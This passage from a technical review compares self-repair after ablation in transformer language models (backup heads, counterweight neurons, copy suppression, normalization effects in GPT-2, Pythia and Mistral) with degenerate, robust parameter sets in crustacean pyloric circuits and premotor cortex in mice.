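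At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of 81 later "directions", which are units smaller than a head, mostly single neurons. Each direction adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in varying amounts. Before running any doses, they had selected directions whose weights make words such as "true" and "wrong" more or less likely. To measure a direction's contribution, E, they replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, where the core was at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how much the margin fell. E includes any effect the direction has through later components. A positive E means that the direction supports the verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it.

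Between −1 and +1, the contributions came close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant, own, is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, using information that reaches it by other routes. The slope, γ, is how strongly the core's signal changes that contribution. One neuron in the last layer of the Mistral model has an own value of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 when the signal is gone, and by almost nothing when the core has its value from the partner statement. The neuron therefore compensates by opposing the verdict less, and at least within that range it never takes over the core's job.

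Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with a negative slope counterweights and the 16 with a positive slope relays. The test concerned only the slope, so these 68 directions respond to the core, though not necessarily in a perfectly straight line.

To test the line, they fitted it at doses of −1, 0 and +1 and used it to predict the contributions at −0.5 and +0.5. It explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model. A slightly curved fit did considerably better, though the curvature hardly changed the slopes. Beyond −1 the responses leveled off. The line is only an approximation, but a good one over the range of values the core takes on real statements.

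Ahmad and colleagues also ran the experiment on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. They treated name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapped the two names. Ten heads in the known circuit are in later layers, where the swap can affect them. Seven of them followed the line, all with negative slopes. These were the third name mover, five heads from the backup group, and head 10.7, whose slope was seven times as steep as the next steepest.

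Two other backups had no measurable response, and head 11.10's response was curved. The curve appears to arise because 11.10 reads the core largely through head 10.7. When the researchers added 10.7 to the core, 11.10's response became nearly straight.

Ahmad and colleagues argue from these results that self-repair has a single explanation, an opposition that is already present and that ablation only releases. As evidence, they could partly predict the size of each unit's slope from the model's weights, without running the model, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four larger models. The weights did not predict whether a slope was positive or negative. The same units also responded in versions of the models from before instruction tuning, the later training that makes a model follow requests.

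### Dormant backups that follow the line

The claim that ablation only releases an existing opposition seems to leave no room for dormant backups, but the equation allows them. Take a unit with an own value of 0.4 and a slope of −0.4:

| Dose | State of the core | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | 0 |
| 0.5 | Signal halved | 0.2 |
| 0 | Signal removed | 0.4 |
| −1 | Signal reversed | 0.8 |

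This unit contributes nothing in the intact model and supports the answer once the signal is gone, so an experimenter would recognize it as a dormant backup. It would also count as a counterweight, because it follows the line exactly and has a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues report a fit for a very similar unit, a neuron in layer 24 of the Mistral model with an own value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. It therefore contributes about 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 without the core's signal.

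In such a unit, the core's signal suppresses support for the right answer that comes from elsewhere. When that signal is removed, the unit acts as a backup, because it supports the right answer with information that did not come from the core. The change can also be called a release of opposition, since the signal had been reducing the unit's contribution.

The slope alone therefore can't distinguish erasure from replacement. In the toy model with u = 1, the erasing component and the gradual replacement both have a slope of −1, but their own values are 0 and 1 respectively. They differ in what they contribute with the signal present and with it removed. From here on, "counterweight" has the narrower sense of a unit whose contribution is negative in the intact model. If its own value is zero or negative, removing the signal can only reduce its opposition to the answer. If its own value is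 positive, it actively supports the answer once the signal is gone.

The evidence favors replacement for the backup heads in GPT-2. Gong and colleagues found that these heads' combined direct contribution to the correct name was already positive before the knockout and nearly tripled afterward. Head 10.7, in contrast, contributes negatively to the correct name in the intact model. The seven heads respond to the name movers in the same direction but have different functions.

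The results at intermediate doses are evidence against a sharp switch. If a unit stayed at zero until most of the core's signal was gone, its contribution at a dose of 0.5 would still be zero, well below the line. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each point is an average over hundreds of pairs of prompts. If units switched on at different doses for different prompts, the average would also rise gradually. Ahmad and colleagues say their results don't rule out components that respond only to ablation.

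### Repair by normalization

Some repair needs no response from any head or neuron, because an ablation also changes S, the number by which the model divides the residual stream before computing its logits. Rushing and Nanda worked out what happens when an experimenter ablates a head with no attention or MLP layers after it. If the divisor changes from S to S′, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

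Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50. A 2 percent change in the divisor makes up for more than half of the loss because it scales the whole logit, not just the head's contribution.

The divisor tends to shrink because components that favor the same answer write similar vectors, so removing one makes the total smaller. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where that head was most useful. The divisor shrank on 91 percent of those tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

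Across several models, they estimate that normalization restores around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because it rests on the filtered and clipped percentages described earlier. They also describe the 30 percent as a share of the self-repair, which is a different fraction. If a head has a direct effect of 1 and the model restores 0.6, a contribution of 0.3 from normalization is 30 percent of the direct effect but half of the repair.

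Ahmad and colleagues, however, find that normalization explains at most 4.5 percent of the change in the units they checked. The two results are compatible because Rushing and Nanda's figure includes the rescaling of the entire logit, while Ahmad and colleagues ask how much rescaling could change one unit's contribution, which is far smaller. With the same 2 percent change, a unit that lowers the margin by 0.8 would lower it by 0.816, a difference of 0.016. Rescaling also can't explain why several units switched from opposition to support at strong enough doses, because it multiplies a contribution by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign.

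The interventions also affect the residual stream differently. Deleting a large output usually shrinks the stream, but swapping in the opposite value doesn't have to. For true statements in the Gemma and Qwen models, the stream grew as the researchers pushed the core further past the partner's value. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization is a source of repair in deletion experiments and that researchers need to control for it. The 4.5 percent figure therefore doesn't justify ignoring normalization in an ordinary ablation.

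### Accounting for the loss

With several mechanisms at work, it helps to know how much each one restores. Gupta and colleagues split the effect of removing name-retrieving heads into parts that add up exactly:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalization

The deficit is the direct effect lost by removing the heads. Release is the reduction in copy suppression, backup is the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers, and normalization is the effect of the new divisor. Harm is the remaining fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names.

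When the ten strongest name-retrieving heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Release supplied 0.32 and backup 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. The suppressors had been lowering the logit difference by 0.41 in the intact model, so release had already removed more than three quarters of their suppression. Release can add little more once the suppressors have stopped suppressing. With twenty or more heads removed, backup contributed at least twice as much as release.

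The backup term counts both heads that begin to supply the answer and MLP neurons that stop erasing it, and it subtracts changes that add to the damage. The equation is exact by definition, so it can't show how much of the repair is true replacement.

Gupta and colleagues used the same accounting to examine why larger Pythia models repair less. A deficit of 0.5 logits did no net harm to the smallest model but left the largest about 0.38 logits worse off. Releasing suppression alone offset about 73 percent of the deficit in the smallest model, but only a little over 10 percent in the largest. The smallest model had more suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2.

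The pattern is less orderly in the calibrated experiment, where the deficits are roughly 0.8 logits. The table splits the backup term into heads and MLP layers, with all values in logits.

| Parameters | Deficit | Release | Backup from heads | Backup from MLPs | Normalization | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
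| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smallest models all repaired the damage fully. The smallest relied mainly on release, and the next two relied almost entirely on other heads. Release was already close to zero at 1 billion parameters, so its decline can't explain why harm appears between 1.4 and 2.8 billion. Over that range, the net contribution of the other heads falls from 0.75 to 0.09 logits.

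Gupta and colleagues ran the blocking test, described earlier for the largest model, on all six models. They wanted to check whether the responses protect the answer, which a sum of contributions doesn't prove. In each model, they blocked the backups, the smallest group of heads that covered 90 percent of the heads' helpful response. As a control, they also blocked heads that had hardly responded. Blocking the backups increased the harm in every model.

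They then blocked the backups and the suppressors together:

| Parameters | Deficit | Harm, nothing blocked | Harm, backups blocked | Harm, both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smallest models, nearly all of the missing direct effect now reached the output. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the backup group was a single head. Blocking that head alone lowered the output by only 0.10 logits, even though the other heads had together added 1.11. Blocking the suppressors as well lowered it by another 0.94. The most likely explanation is that the suppressors suppressed less when the backup head could not respond, which compensated for the blocked head. Blocking one response at a time can therefore underestimate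 its contribution, much as ablating one component at a time can underestimate that component's.

In the larger models, the harm was greater than the deficit when both responses were blocked. Either removing the name-retrieving heads did further damage through the components that depend on them, or the blocking itself caused damage.

### Why self-repair exists

A model in normal use never has its heads removed, so it is odd that training produces anything that compensates for their removal. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as an explanation. Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't come to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without any dropout, and McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, also trained without it. Self-repair can therefore arise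 without dropout, though dropout might strengthen it in models that use it.

In a related conjecture, McGrath and colleagues suggest that some of the many small weight updates that make up training may temporarily break a component. These failures would act as a kind of "natural dropout", and a model that could tolerate them would do better during training. Testing this would require showing that components do break in this way and that models with more breakage develop more repair.

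Self-repair could also be a side effect of putting the model into a state that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but became more cautious after discovering the role of normalization. They suggest that other instances of self-repair may be equally uninteresting.

The later experiments make it hard to explain all self-repair this way. Ahmad and colleagues saw responses while the core neurons stayed within the range of values they have on real statements, though combining one statement's core with the rest of another may still be unnatural. Gupta and colleagues saw repair after rounding the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M, which left those heads running. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the output fell by only 0.54. The rounding was deliberately crude, but companies do round the weights of models they deploy.

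Rushing and Nanda tentatively favor the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer acts to reduce the remaining error in the residual stream's current prediction. Several heads may be able to supply a missing name, and once the earliest one does so, the later ones have nothing to correct. If an experimenter removes that head, the error remains for the next one to correct. This is roughly the gradual replacement rule in the toy model, where the later component supplies the difference between the target and what is already present.

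Two reported experiments fit the hypothesis. In one, the backup heads began to move names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which suggests that both groups respond to the same cue. In the other, adding some heads' outputs back into their own inputs made certain heads contribute less, and the reduction grew with the amount added, as if the heads had detected that the task was already done. Other heads contributed more, however, which the hypothesis doesn't predict. The hypothesis is also hard to apply to tasks that several heads must carry out in a fixed order, since a later layer can't easily repeat the whole sequence.

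Copy suppression may exist for reasons unrelated to damage. An overconfident model incurs a high loss in training when it is wrong, and McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 reduces GPT-2's overconfidence. They caution that this effect could be incidental, and that the head may have formed to correct naive copying by earlier heads. In either case, the head is useful in the intact model, and self-repair is a by-product.

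The same idea might explain part of the trend with model size. Gupta and colleagues estimated what each Pythia model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. In the four smaller models, the preference for the right name over the wrong one rose above its final value and then fell back, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. They suggest that smaller models overshoot and depend on later suppression to correct this, which leaves more suppression to release after damage. The overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, but the researchers manipulated neither. The overshoot also disappears from the averages when they compare the right name with all other tokens instead of just the wrong name, so any correction may affect only the choice between the two names.

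## Pyloric circuits with different parameters and the same rhythm

Each crab or lobster grows its own pyloric circuit, whereas every copy of GPT-2 has the same weights, so all the experiments on GPT-2's backup heads and suppressors concern one set of parameters. Researchers have used simulations to find out how different two pyloric circuits can be and still produce the same rhythm, and have measured cells from many animals to see how much real circuits differ. They have also found that circuits with similar rhythms often fail in different ways under stress.

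### Twenty million model circuits

Prinz and colleagues wanted to know how precisely a circuit's conductances must be set to produce the pyloric rhythm. They reduced the circuit to three model cells, one for the pacemaker (the AB neuron and both PD neurons), one for LP, and one for all the PY neurons. Seven synapses connected them: a fast and a slow one from the pacemaker to each of the other two cells, one from LP back to the pacemaker, and one in each direction between LP and PY.

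Each model cell had eight membrane conductances. Prinz and colleagues took cells from an earlier collection of almost 1.7 million model neurons instead of varying these conductances one by one. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved like the real cells do in isolation. For instance, after a weak burst of inhibition, an LP candidate had to start firing again within 250 milliseconds, and a PY candidate after 300 to 500 milliseconds.

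Even these single cells can behave similarly with different conductances. One pacemaker has four times the sodium conductance of another and twice the calcium-dependent potassium conductance, but in isolation they burst every 1.46 and 1.49 seconds.

Each synapse could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens, and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1. With four synapses at five strengths and three at six, the number of possible circuits is:

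(5 × 5 × 6 cell combinations) × (5⁴ × 6³ synapse combinations) = 20,250,000

Prinz and colleagues simulated all the circuits and applied two tests. A circuit was "pyloric-like" if, in every cycle, the pacemaker's burst ended before LP's began, and LP's burst began before PY's began and ended before PY's ended. To be "pyloric", a circuit also had to fall within two standard deviations of the mean for 99 lobsters on each of 15 measures, such as the period, the length of each burst and the delays between bursts. The period, for example, could be anywhere from 0.95 to 2.07 seconds.

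| | Circuits | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Pyloric-like | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Pyloric | 452,516 | 2.2% |

A circuit assembled at random from these parts would therefore fail the stricter test about 98 percent of the time. But the circuits that passed had little else in common. All 150 combinations of cells occurred among the pyloric circuits, and six of the seven synapses occurred at every strength from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1 percent of the pyloric circuits. Physiologists had already found that this synapse is weak in real animals.

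To illustrate the result, Prinz and colleagues picked two circuits that had very similar voltage traces but differed by at least a factor of three in every conductance plotted. This pair is not a typical case. The simulations also used nonzero synapse strengths spaced at least threefold apart, so any two circuits with different nonzero strengths at a synapse had to differ there by at least a factor of three.

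For a more systematic comparison, Prinz and colleagues chose three pyloric circuits, with a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm, and collected all the others that came within 10 percent of each one on all 15 measures. This gave groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits. Within each group, most synapses still varied in strength over the full range. The choice of pacemaker was more restricted, because the pacemaker's own period largely sets the period of the circuit.

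Some of the simulated pyloric circuits had synapses with a strength of zero, so a circuit can produce the rhythm without a connection that others have. An animal that has the connection might still be harmed by losing it, since the rest of its circuit may depend on it. Prinz and colleagues add that their model cells all fired periodically in isolation. If real cells are chaotic on their own, a synapse that looks unnecessary in the simulations may keep the rhythm regular.

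The finding that circuits with different parameters can produce the same rhythm doesn't seem to depend on the details of the ion channels. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a search for pyloric rhythms in a simpler type of network with 15 parameters. In one collection of circuits, the neurons always started and stopped bursting in the same order, but seven of the parameters each spanned more than 94 percent of their allowed range.

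### When the average neuron doesn't work

A common way to build a model neuron is to measure each conductance in several animals and use the means. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, showed a case where this fails. They simulated 2,000 neurons with random values for five conductances and found 164 that fired one spike per burst. They built a neuron with the average conductances of those 164, and it fired three spikes per burst.

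The table gives the two conductances that mattered most, in millisiemens per square centimeter, for three of the one-spike neurons and for the average.

| Neuron | Sodium | Delayed-rectifier potassium | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 400 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 2 | 50 | 20 | 1 |
| Example 3 | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| Average of all 164 | 283 | 38 | 3 |

To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough sodium conductance to trigger it and enough potassium conductance to reset the voltage after the first. If either conductance is low, the neuron fires only once. On a graph of the two conductances, the one-spike neurons therefore form an L, with one arm along each axis. Their average falls between the arms, where neither conductance is low enough to prevent a second spike.

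Conductances near the average worked little better. Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more neurons from within one standard deviation of the mean, accounting for how the conductances varied together. Only 28 percent fired one spike per burst.

Averaging does work for some groups. When Golowasch and colleagues averaged the neurons that fired two spikes per burst, the resulting neuron also fired two, and the same held for each larger number of spikes. But an experimenter who measures one conductance at a time can't tell when averaging will fail. In one-spike neurons, they would find that sodium and potassium conductances both tend to be low, but not that a neuron with a high value of one needs a low value of the other. To see this, they would have to measure both in the same cell.

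### Paths between distant solutions

The 2004 simulations used 16 fixed versions of the cells, which limited what they could show about trade-offs between membrane conductances. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) varied all 31 parameters of a similar model, 24 in the membranes and seven at the synapses. They could not test every combination, because even two values per parameter would give more than two billion circuits.

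They instead simulated circuits with randomly chosen parameters and trained a neural network to infer, from features of a rhythm, the parameters that could have produced it. They then gave the network 18 features of a recording from a real crab. The network returned a probability distribution over all 31 parameters, with high probability density for sets that fit the recording and density close to zero for those that don't.

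As in the earlier simulations, many conductances could take almost any value in the tested range. Gonçalves and colleagues drew two very different parameter sets from the distribution and confirmed that both produced a rhythm much like the crab's. They then tested whether the two sets belonged to one connected region or to separate regions with only failing circuits between them. They found a path between the sets along which the parameters changed substantially but the rhythm hardly changed. Moving off the path in the most harmful direction soon destroyed the rhythm.

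A path between working circuits could matter to an animal because, as *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity* notes, neurons constantly replace and modify their ion channels. If working circuits formed separate islands, a circuit could move between them only by losing its rhythm on the way or by making a sudden jump. With a path, it could gradually change a great deal without losing its rhythm. Gonçalves and colleagues did not show that all working circuits are connected, and they acknowledge that an isolated island elsewhere is hard to rule out.

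The wide ranges also make each circuit seem freer to vary than it is. When Gonçalves and colleagues picked each of the 31 parameters independently from its own range of likely values, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm. Each value was plausible on its own, but the values usually did not work together, which is also why averaging fails.

Most pairs of parameters were only weakly correlated across the working circuits, but this is compatible with the need for tuning. Suppose a circuit works only if one conductance equals the sum of 20 others. Across many working circuits, each of the 20 may be only weakly correlated with the total, because the other 19 vary as well. But if those 19 stay fixed, the remaining one has to change by exactly as much as the total.

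Gonçalves and colleagues therefore took 500 working circuits and, in each, held all but two parameters fixed. To keep the circuit working, the other two usually had to stay within a narrow band and often had to change together. These correlations were much stronger than those found when all the parameters varied, especially between conductances in the same cell.

Two of the trade-offs match experiments. The first is between the A current, a brief potassium current that lowers a cell's voltage, and the H current, which turns on when the cell is inhibited and raises the voltage again. In all three model cells, a circuit with more of one needed more of the other. Experimenters who made PD and LP neurons produce extra channels for the A current found that the H current increased too. The second is between the H current and the strength of the synapses onto the same cell. Experimenters had added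 artificial conductances to real PD and LP neurons and found that different combinations of the two could lead to similar activity. The agreement is only qualitative, but the model was fitted to a rhythm, without using data from these experiments.

### Changing channels and changing synapses

A circuit could tolerate large changes in some parameters but fail after small changes in others. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) compared the effects of changing synaptic conductances and "intrinsic" conductances, which are those in the cells' own membranes. They used an optimization procedure to find 100 model circuits with similar pyloric rhythms but widely different parameters. Each circuit had 27 intrinsic conductances and seven synaptic ones.

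They then changed either all the intrinsic conductances or all the synaptic ones, using the rule:

new conductance = old conductance × (1 + δU)

U is a random number between −1 and 1, drawn separately for each conductance, and δ sets the size of the change. At δ = 0.1, each conductance changes by up to 10 percent, and at δ = 1 it can fall anywhere between zero and twice its original value. Fournier and colleagues tried 1,000 random changes for each circuit at each of 11 values of δ. They used a trained classifier, which they checked by hand against thousands of traces, to determine whether each result was still pyloric.

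Larger changes broke more circuits. In all 100 models, changes to the intrinsic conductances did more damage than changes to the synapses.

The comparison is slightly uneven because it changes 27 conductances in one case and seven in the other, and changing more conductances gives more chances to disrupt the rhythm. But Fournier and colleagues also mapped two of the models while changing only two conductances at a time. The models kept the rhythm in 49 to 61 percent of combinations within the δ = 1 range when sodium and delayed-rectifier potassium changed in the same cell, and in 62 to 94 percent when pairs of synapses changed. This supports the main result, although sodium and delayed-rectifier potassium are the cell's two largest conductances and may be unusually sensitive.

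One likely reason that synapses matter less is that all the synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, and inhibition saturates. The current through a synapse is:

I = g · s · (V − E)

Here g is the synapse's maximal conductance, s is how active it is, V is the receiving cell's voltage, and E is the voltage the synapse pulls the cell toward. If E is −80 millivolts and the cell is at −50, the difference driving the current is 30 millivolts. Once a strong synapse has pulled the cell to −75, only 5 millivolts remain, so strengthening the synapse further has little effect. Excitatory synapses can trigger other currents that amplify their effect, so Fournier and colleagues caution that a circuit with mostly excitatory synapses may behave differently.

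The 100 models also differed considerably in how much change they could tolerate. A plausible explanation from Fournier and colleagues is that similar voltage traces can come from different mixtures of currents. For example, the delayed-rectifier current contributes more to LP's activity in one model than in another, so the same change to that current would affect the two models differently.

### Do real animals vary this much?

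A simulation that finds working parameter sets doesn't show that any animal uses them. Lobsters might use only a small part of the range that the models cover. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues raised this kind of objection to the 2004 study. They questioned whether a database of models is a suitable way to learn how real circuits are built, and concluded that the matter was still open.

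Measurements from animals are a better guide. In 22 preparations, Golowasch and colleagues measured three potassium conductances in the inferior cardiac neuron, an identifiable cell in the crab's stomatogastric ganglion. The highest value was 2.9 to 4.0 times the lowest, depending on the conductance.

Other researchers have measured messenger RNA (mRNA), the copy of a gene from which a cell makes protein, as an indication of how many channels of each type a cell produces. According to *Modeling the Influence of Ion Channels on Neuron Dynamics in Drosophila*, David Schulz and colleagues found that mRNA for the potassium channel Shab varied two- to fourfold in motor neurons of the crustacean stomatogastric system. Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues (2009) also found three- to ninefold ranges in mRNA for eight ion channels in the large cells that drive the crab's heart (*Correlations in Ion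 Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*).

Some of this spread could be measurement error. Each crab has two PD neurons with the same role, so comparing them provides a check. If the differences between crabs were mostly error, the two PD neurons of one crab should differ about as much as PD neurons from two different crabs. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* describes this comparison for the channel that carries the H current. The channel's mRNA varied three- to fourfold between crabs but was closely matched in the two cells of each crab. At least for this channel, most of the variation between crabs appears to be real.

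The conductances also don't vary independently. The first correlation found in the lobster ganglion was between the A and H currents, which increase together. *Using Multi-Compartment Ensemble Modeling As an Investigative Tool* reports that Hudson and Prinz found the same correlation in a database of model neurons. Tobin and colleagues found correlations between many pairs of channels in the heart cells. Which channels are correlated depends on the cell type. Schulz and colleagues found that mRNA levels for Shab and a sodium channel were correlated in gastric mill neurons, which belong to a neighboring circuit, but not in the other types they examined.

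mRNA is an imperfect stand-in for conductance, however. Viteri, Temporal and Schulz (2024), in *Distinct Strategies Regulate Correlated Ion Channel mRNAs and Ionic Currents*, studied the crab's lateral gastric neuron, which is active only in episodes. Its potassium currents were correlated with one another while the cell was silent, whereas the mRNAs for the corresponding channels were correlated when it was active. A correlation between mRNAs therefore doesn't guarantee one between the currents at the same moment.

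These measurements partly answer the objection. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that every animal closely follows a single blueprint, and the models also predict the correlation between the A and H currents. As in real animals, the pacemaker in most pyloric circuits from the 2004 simulations inhibited LP mainly through its fast synapse and had a strong slow synapse onto PY.

But animals probably use only some of the parameter combinations that the models allow. Simulated synapses ranged from absent to 100 nanosiemens, while the measured ranges for channels are mostly between two- and sixfold. Correlations restrict the combinations further. The figure of 452,516 also depends on which synapse strengths and cells Prinz and colleagues tested, so it isn't an estimate of how many kinds of pyloric circuit exist in nature. And because the measurements cover only a few channels per cell,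 they aren't enough to place any one crab in the 31-dimensional space that Gonçalves and colleagues explored.

The rhythm also varies between animals. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues, 2022) compared 346 crabs under normal laboratory conditions and found that every measured feature of the rhythm varied more between crabs than within one crab. In lobsters, the period can vary two- to threefold, although the relative timing of the cells is much more consistent. Some of the variation in conductances may therefore change the rhythm instead of being cancelled out.

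### Heat, acidity and potassium

Crabs encounter changes in temperature and acidity in the sea, and their pyloric rhythm tolerates a good deal of both. In an abstract for the 27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (2018), Marder reports that all the animals tested coped remarkably well with large changes. More extreme changes made the rhythm "crash", and Marder argues that these crashes reveal differences in the underlying parameters that can't be seen in the normal rhythm.

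Crashes are hard to compare because the usual measures, such as the period, have no clear meaning once a rhythm becomes irregular. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues instead cut recordings from 426 crabs into 94,844 segments of 20 seconds and described each segment by the timing of PD and LP spikes. They used software to place similar segments close together on a map, then labeled the clusters by hand. They found 11 states besides the regular rhythm. In one, PD bursts normally while LP skips cycles or fires single spikes. In others, one or both cells are silent, or both fire irregularly.

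Four kinds of stress all made the regular rhythm less common, but the path to failure differed:

| Stress | Did some circuits fall silent? | Did burst timing become more variable before the regular rhythm broke down? |
|---|---|---|
| Low pH (below 6.5) | Yes | Yes |
| High pH (above 9.5) | No | No |
| High potassium (2.5 times normal) | Yes | Yes |
| High temperature (above 25 °C) | Yes | No |

At high pH, every loss of the regular rhythm began with the LP neuron weakening or skipping cycles. Under the other stresses, circuits lost it in more varied ways. Every circuit that went from a regular rhythm to silence passed through at least one intermediate state, so a collapse takes longer than 20 seconds.

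The pH results come from only six crabs, compared with 20 for potassium and 61 for the analysis of how rhythms break down in the heat, so they are weak evidence about crabs in general. The contrast between stresses still shows that a circuit's robustness depends on the kind of stress. According to Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues, earlier work had found that a neuron's tolerance of pH changes has only a moderate effect on its tolerance of heat.

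Circuits from different crabs also crash differently under the same stress. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (Onasch and Gjorgjieva, 2020) cites this as a known effect of extreme temperatures. Responses to the loss of neuromodulatory input also vary strikingly between animals. The natural explanation is that the circuits had different conductances all along, but the recordings on the map contain only spike times, so they can't link a particular crash to a particular set of conductances.

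Some of the variety may also come from the experiment. About a fifth of the segments that Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues recorded under normal conditions were already irregular. They suspect that damage during dissection caused this, and found that the regular rhythm was less common when experimenters had pierced cells with electrodes.

In a simulation, the parameters are known and nothing gets damaged by accident. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* reports that model neurons with different conductances can behave alike at one potassium concentration and differently at another, although some pairs behave alike at both. Hidden differences in conductance are therefore enough to produce different failures, which makes them a more credible explanation for the different failures in crabs too.

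### Removing one conductance from similar circuits

Heat and acidity affect many channels at once, so they are only loosely comparable to a knockout. Onasch and Gjorgjieva came closer to a knockout by removing one conductance at a time from simulated circuits. Their circuits were simpler than the pyloric circuit, with two cells that inhibit each other and fire in turn. The cells were based on the crab's LP neuron and had seven types of channel.

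They built 7,690 of these circuits with different conductances. In all of them, the two cells fired almost exactly half a cycle apart. They then lowered one conductance in one cell to zero in 15 steps, and in a separate test raised it to twice its normal value. A circuit scored 1 if its timing stayed the same at every step and 0 if it failed at the first step. The simulated cells could not adjust their other conductances, so the results correspond to the period just after damage, before a living cell could respond by making more or fewer channels.

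Some changes affected nearly every circuit in much the same way. Raising the fast calcium conductance was usually harmless, while lowering the H conductance disrupted most circuits, typically by silencing the affected cell. But lowering the slow calcium conductance produced scores spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. Some circuits kept their timing until the conductance was almost gone, and others failed almost as soon as it began to fall, although their outputs had been alike before the knockout.

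This shows directly, at least in a model, that circuits with the same output under normal conditions can respond differently to a knockout. It also supports Bernard's thought experiment, in which blocking one type of channel weakens the rhythm in some animals and has no effect in another. By Paclet and Duprat's standard, these circuits are degenerate and not merely redundant, since a disturbance that disables some of them spares others.

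Whether a circuit survived one knockout was also a poor predictor of whether it would survive another. Across the 7,690 circuits, the scores for most pairs of changes were uncorrelated. But some changes, such as lowering the calcium-dependent potassium conductance and raising the H conductance, tended to spare or disrupt the same circuits. Both of these changes make it harder for a cell to end its burst.

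Most of the changes that caused a failure silenced the cell whose conductances had not been changed. Lowering the fast calcium conductance or either of two potassium conductances did this particularly often, and more than half of the circuits failed.

Onasch and Gjorgjieva then compared groups of circuits that shared the altered cell but had different partners and synapses. In some groups, the same change barely affected the rhythm with one partner but soon stopped it with another. In other groups, the partner made little difference. An experimenter who knew every conductance in the altered cell would therefore still need to know the rest of the circuit to predict the knockout's effect.

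## Sudden and lasting removal in nervous systems

The simulated cells in Onasch and Gjorgjieva's knockouts could not adjust to the loss of a conductance, and a transformer cannot adjust either, because its weights stay fixed during a forward pass. Living nervous systems can adjust over several timescales. One brain area may restore activity in another within a second or two, cells can change their channels over hours or days, and an embryo with a mutation can develop differently from the start. The result of a biological knockout may therefore depend on when the experimenter measures it, and only the fastest responses are directly comparable to self-repair.

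### Silencing one hemisphere or both

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, to briefly silence a large part of the premotor cortex in mice preparing a movement. When they silenced it in one hemisphere, the activity specific to the planned movement quickly returned. The activity did not return after they silenced both hemispheres, which suggests that the untouched hemisphere had supplied the missing information. When they cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibers between the hemispheres, each hemisphere could hold the plan by itself.

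*Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, shows how well this works and when it fails. A mouse felt the position of a pole with its whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and then licked left or right for water. During the wait, many neurons in both hemispheres fired at different rates depending on which way the mouse was about to lick. This difference, called selectivity, averaged 2.87 spikes per second at the end of a normal wait. When Chen and colleagues briefly silenced one hemisphere during the wait, selectivity at the end averaged 2.24, or 78 percent of normal. The mice chose correctly in 77 percent of those trials, compared with 84 percent of normal ones. Silencing both hemispheres eliminated the selectivity.

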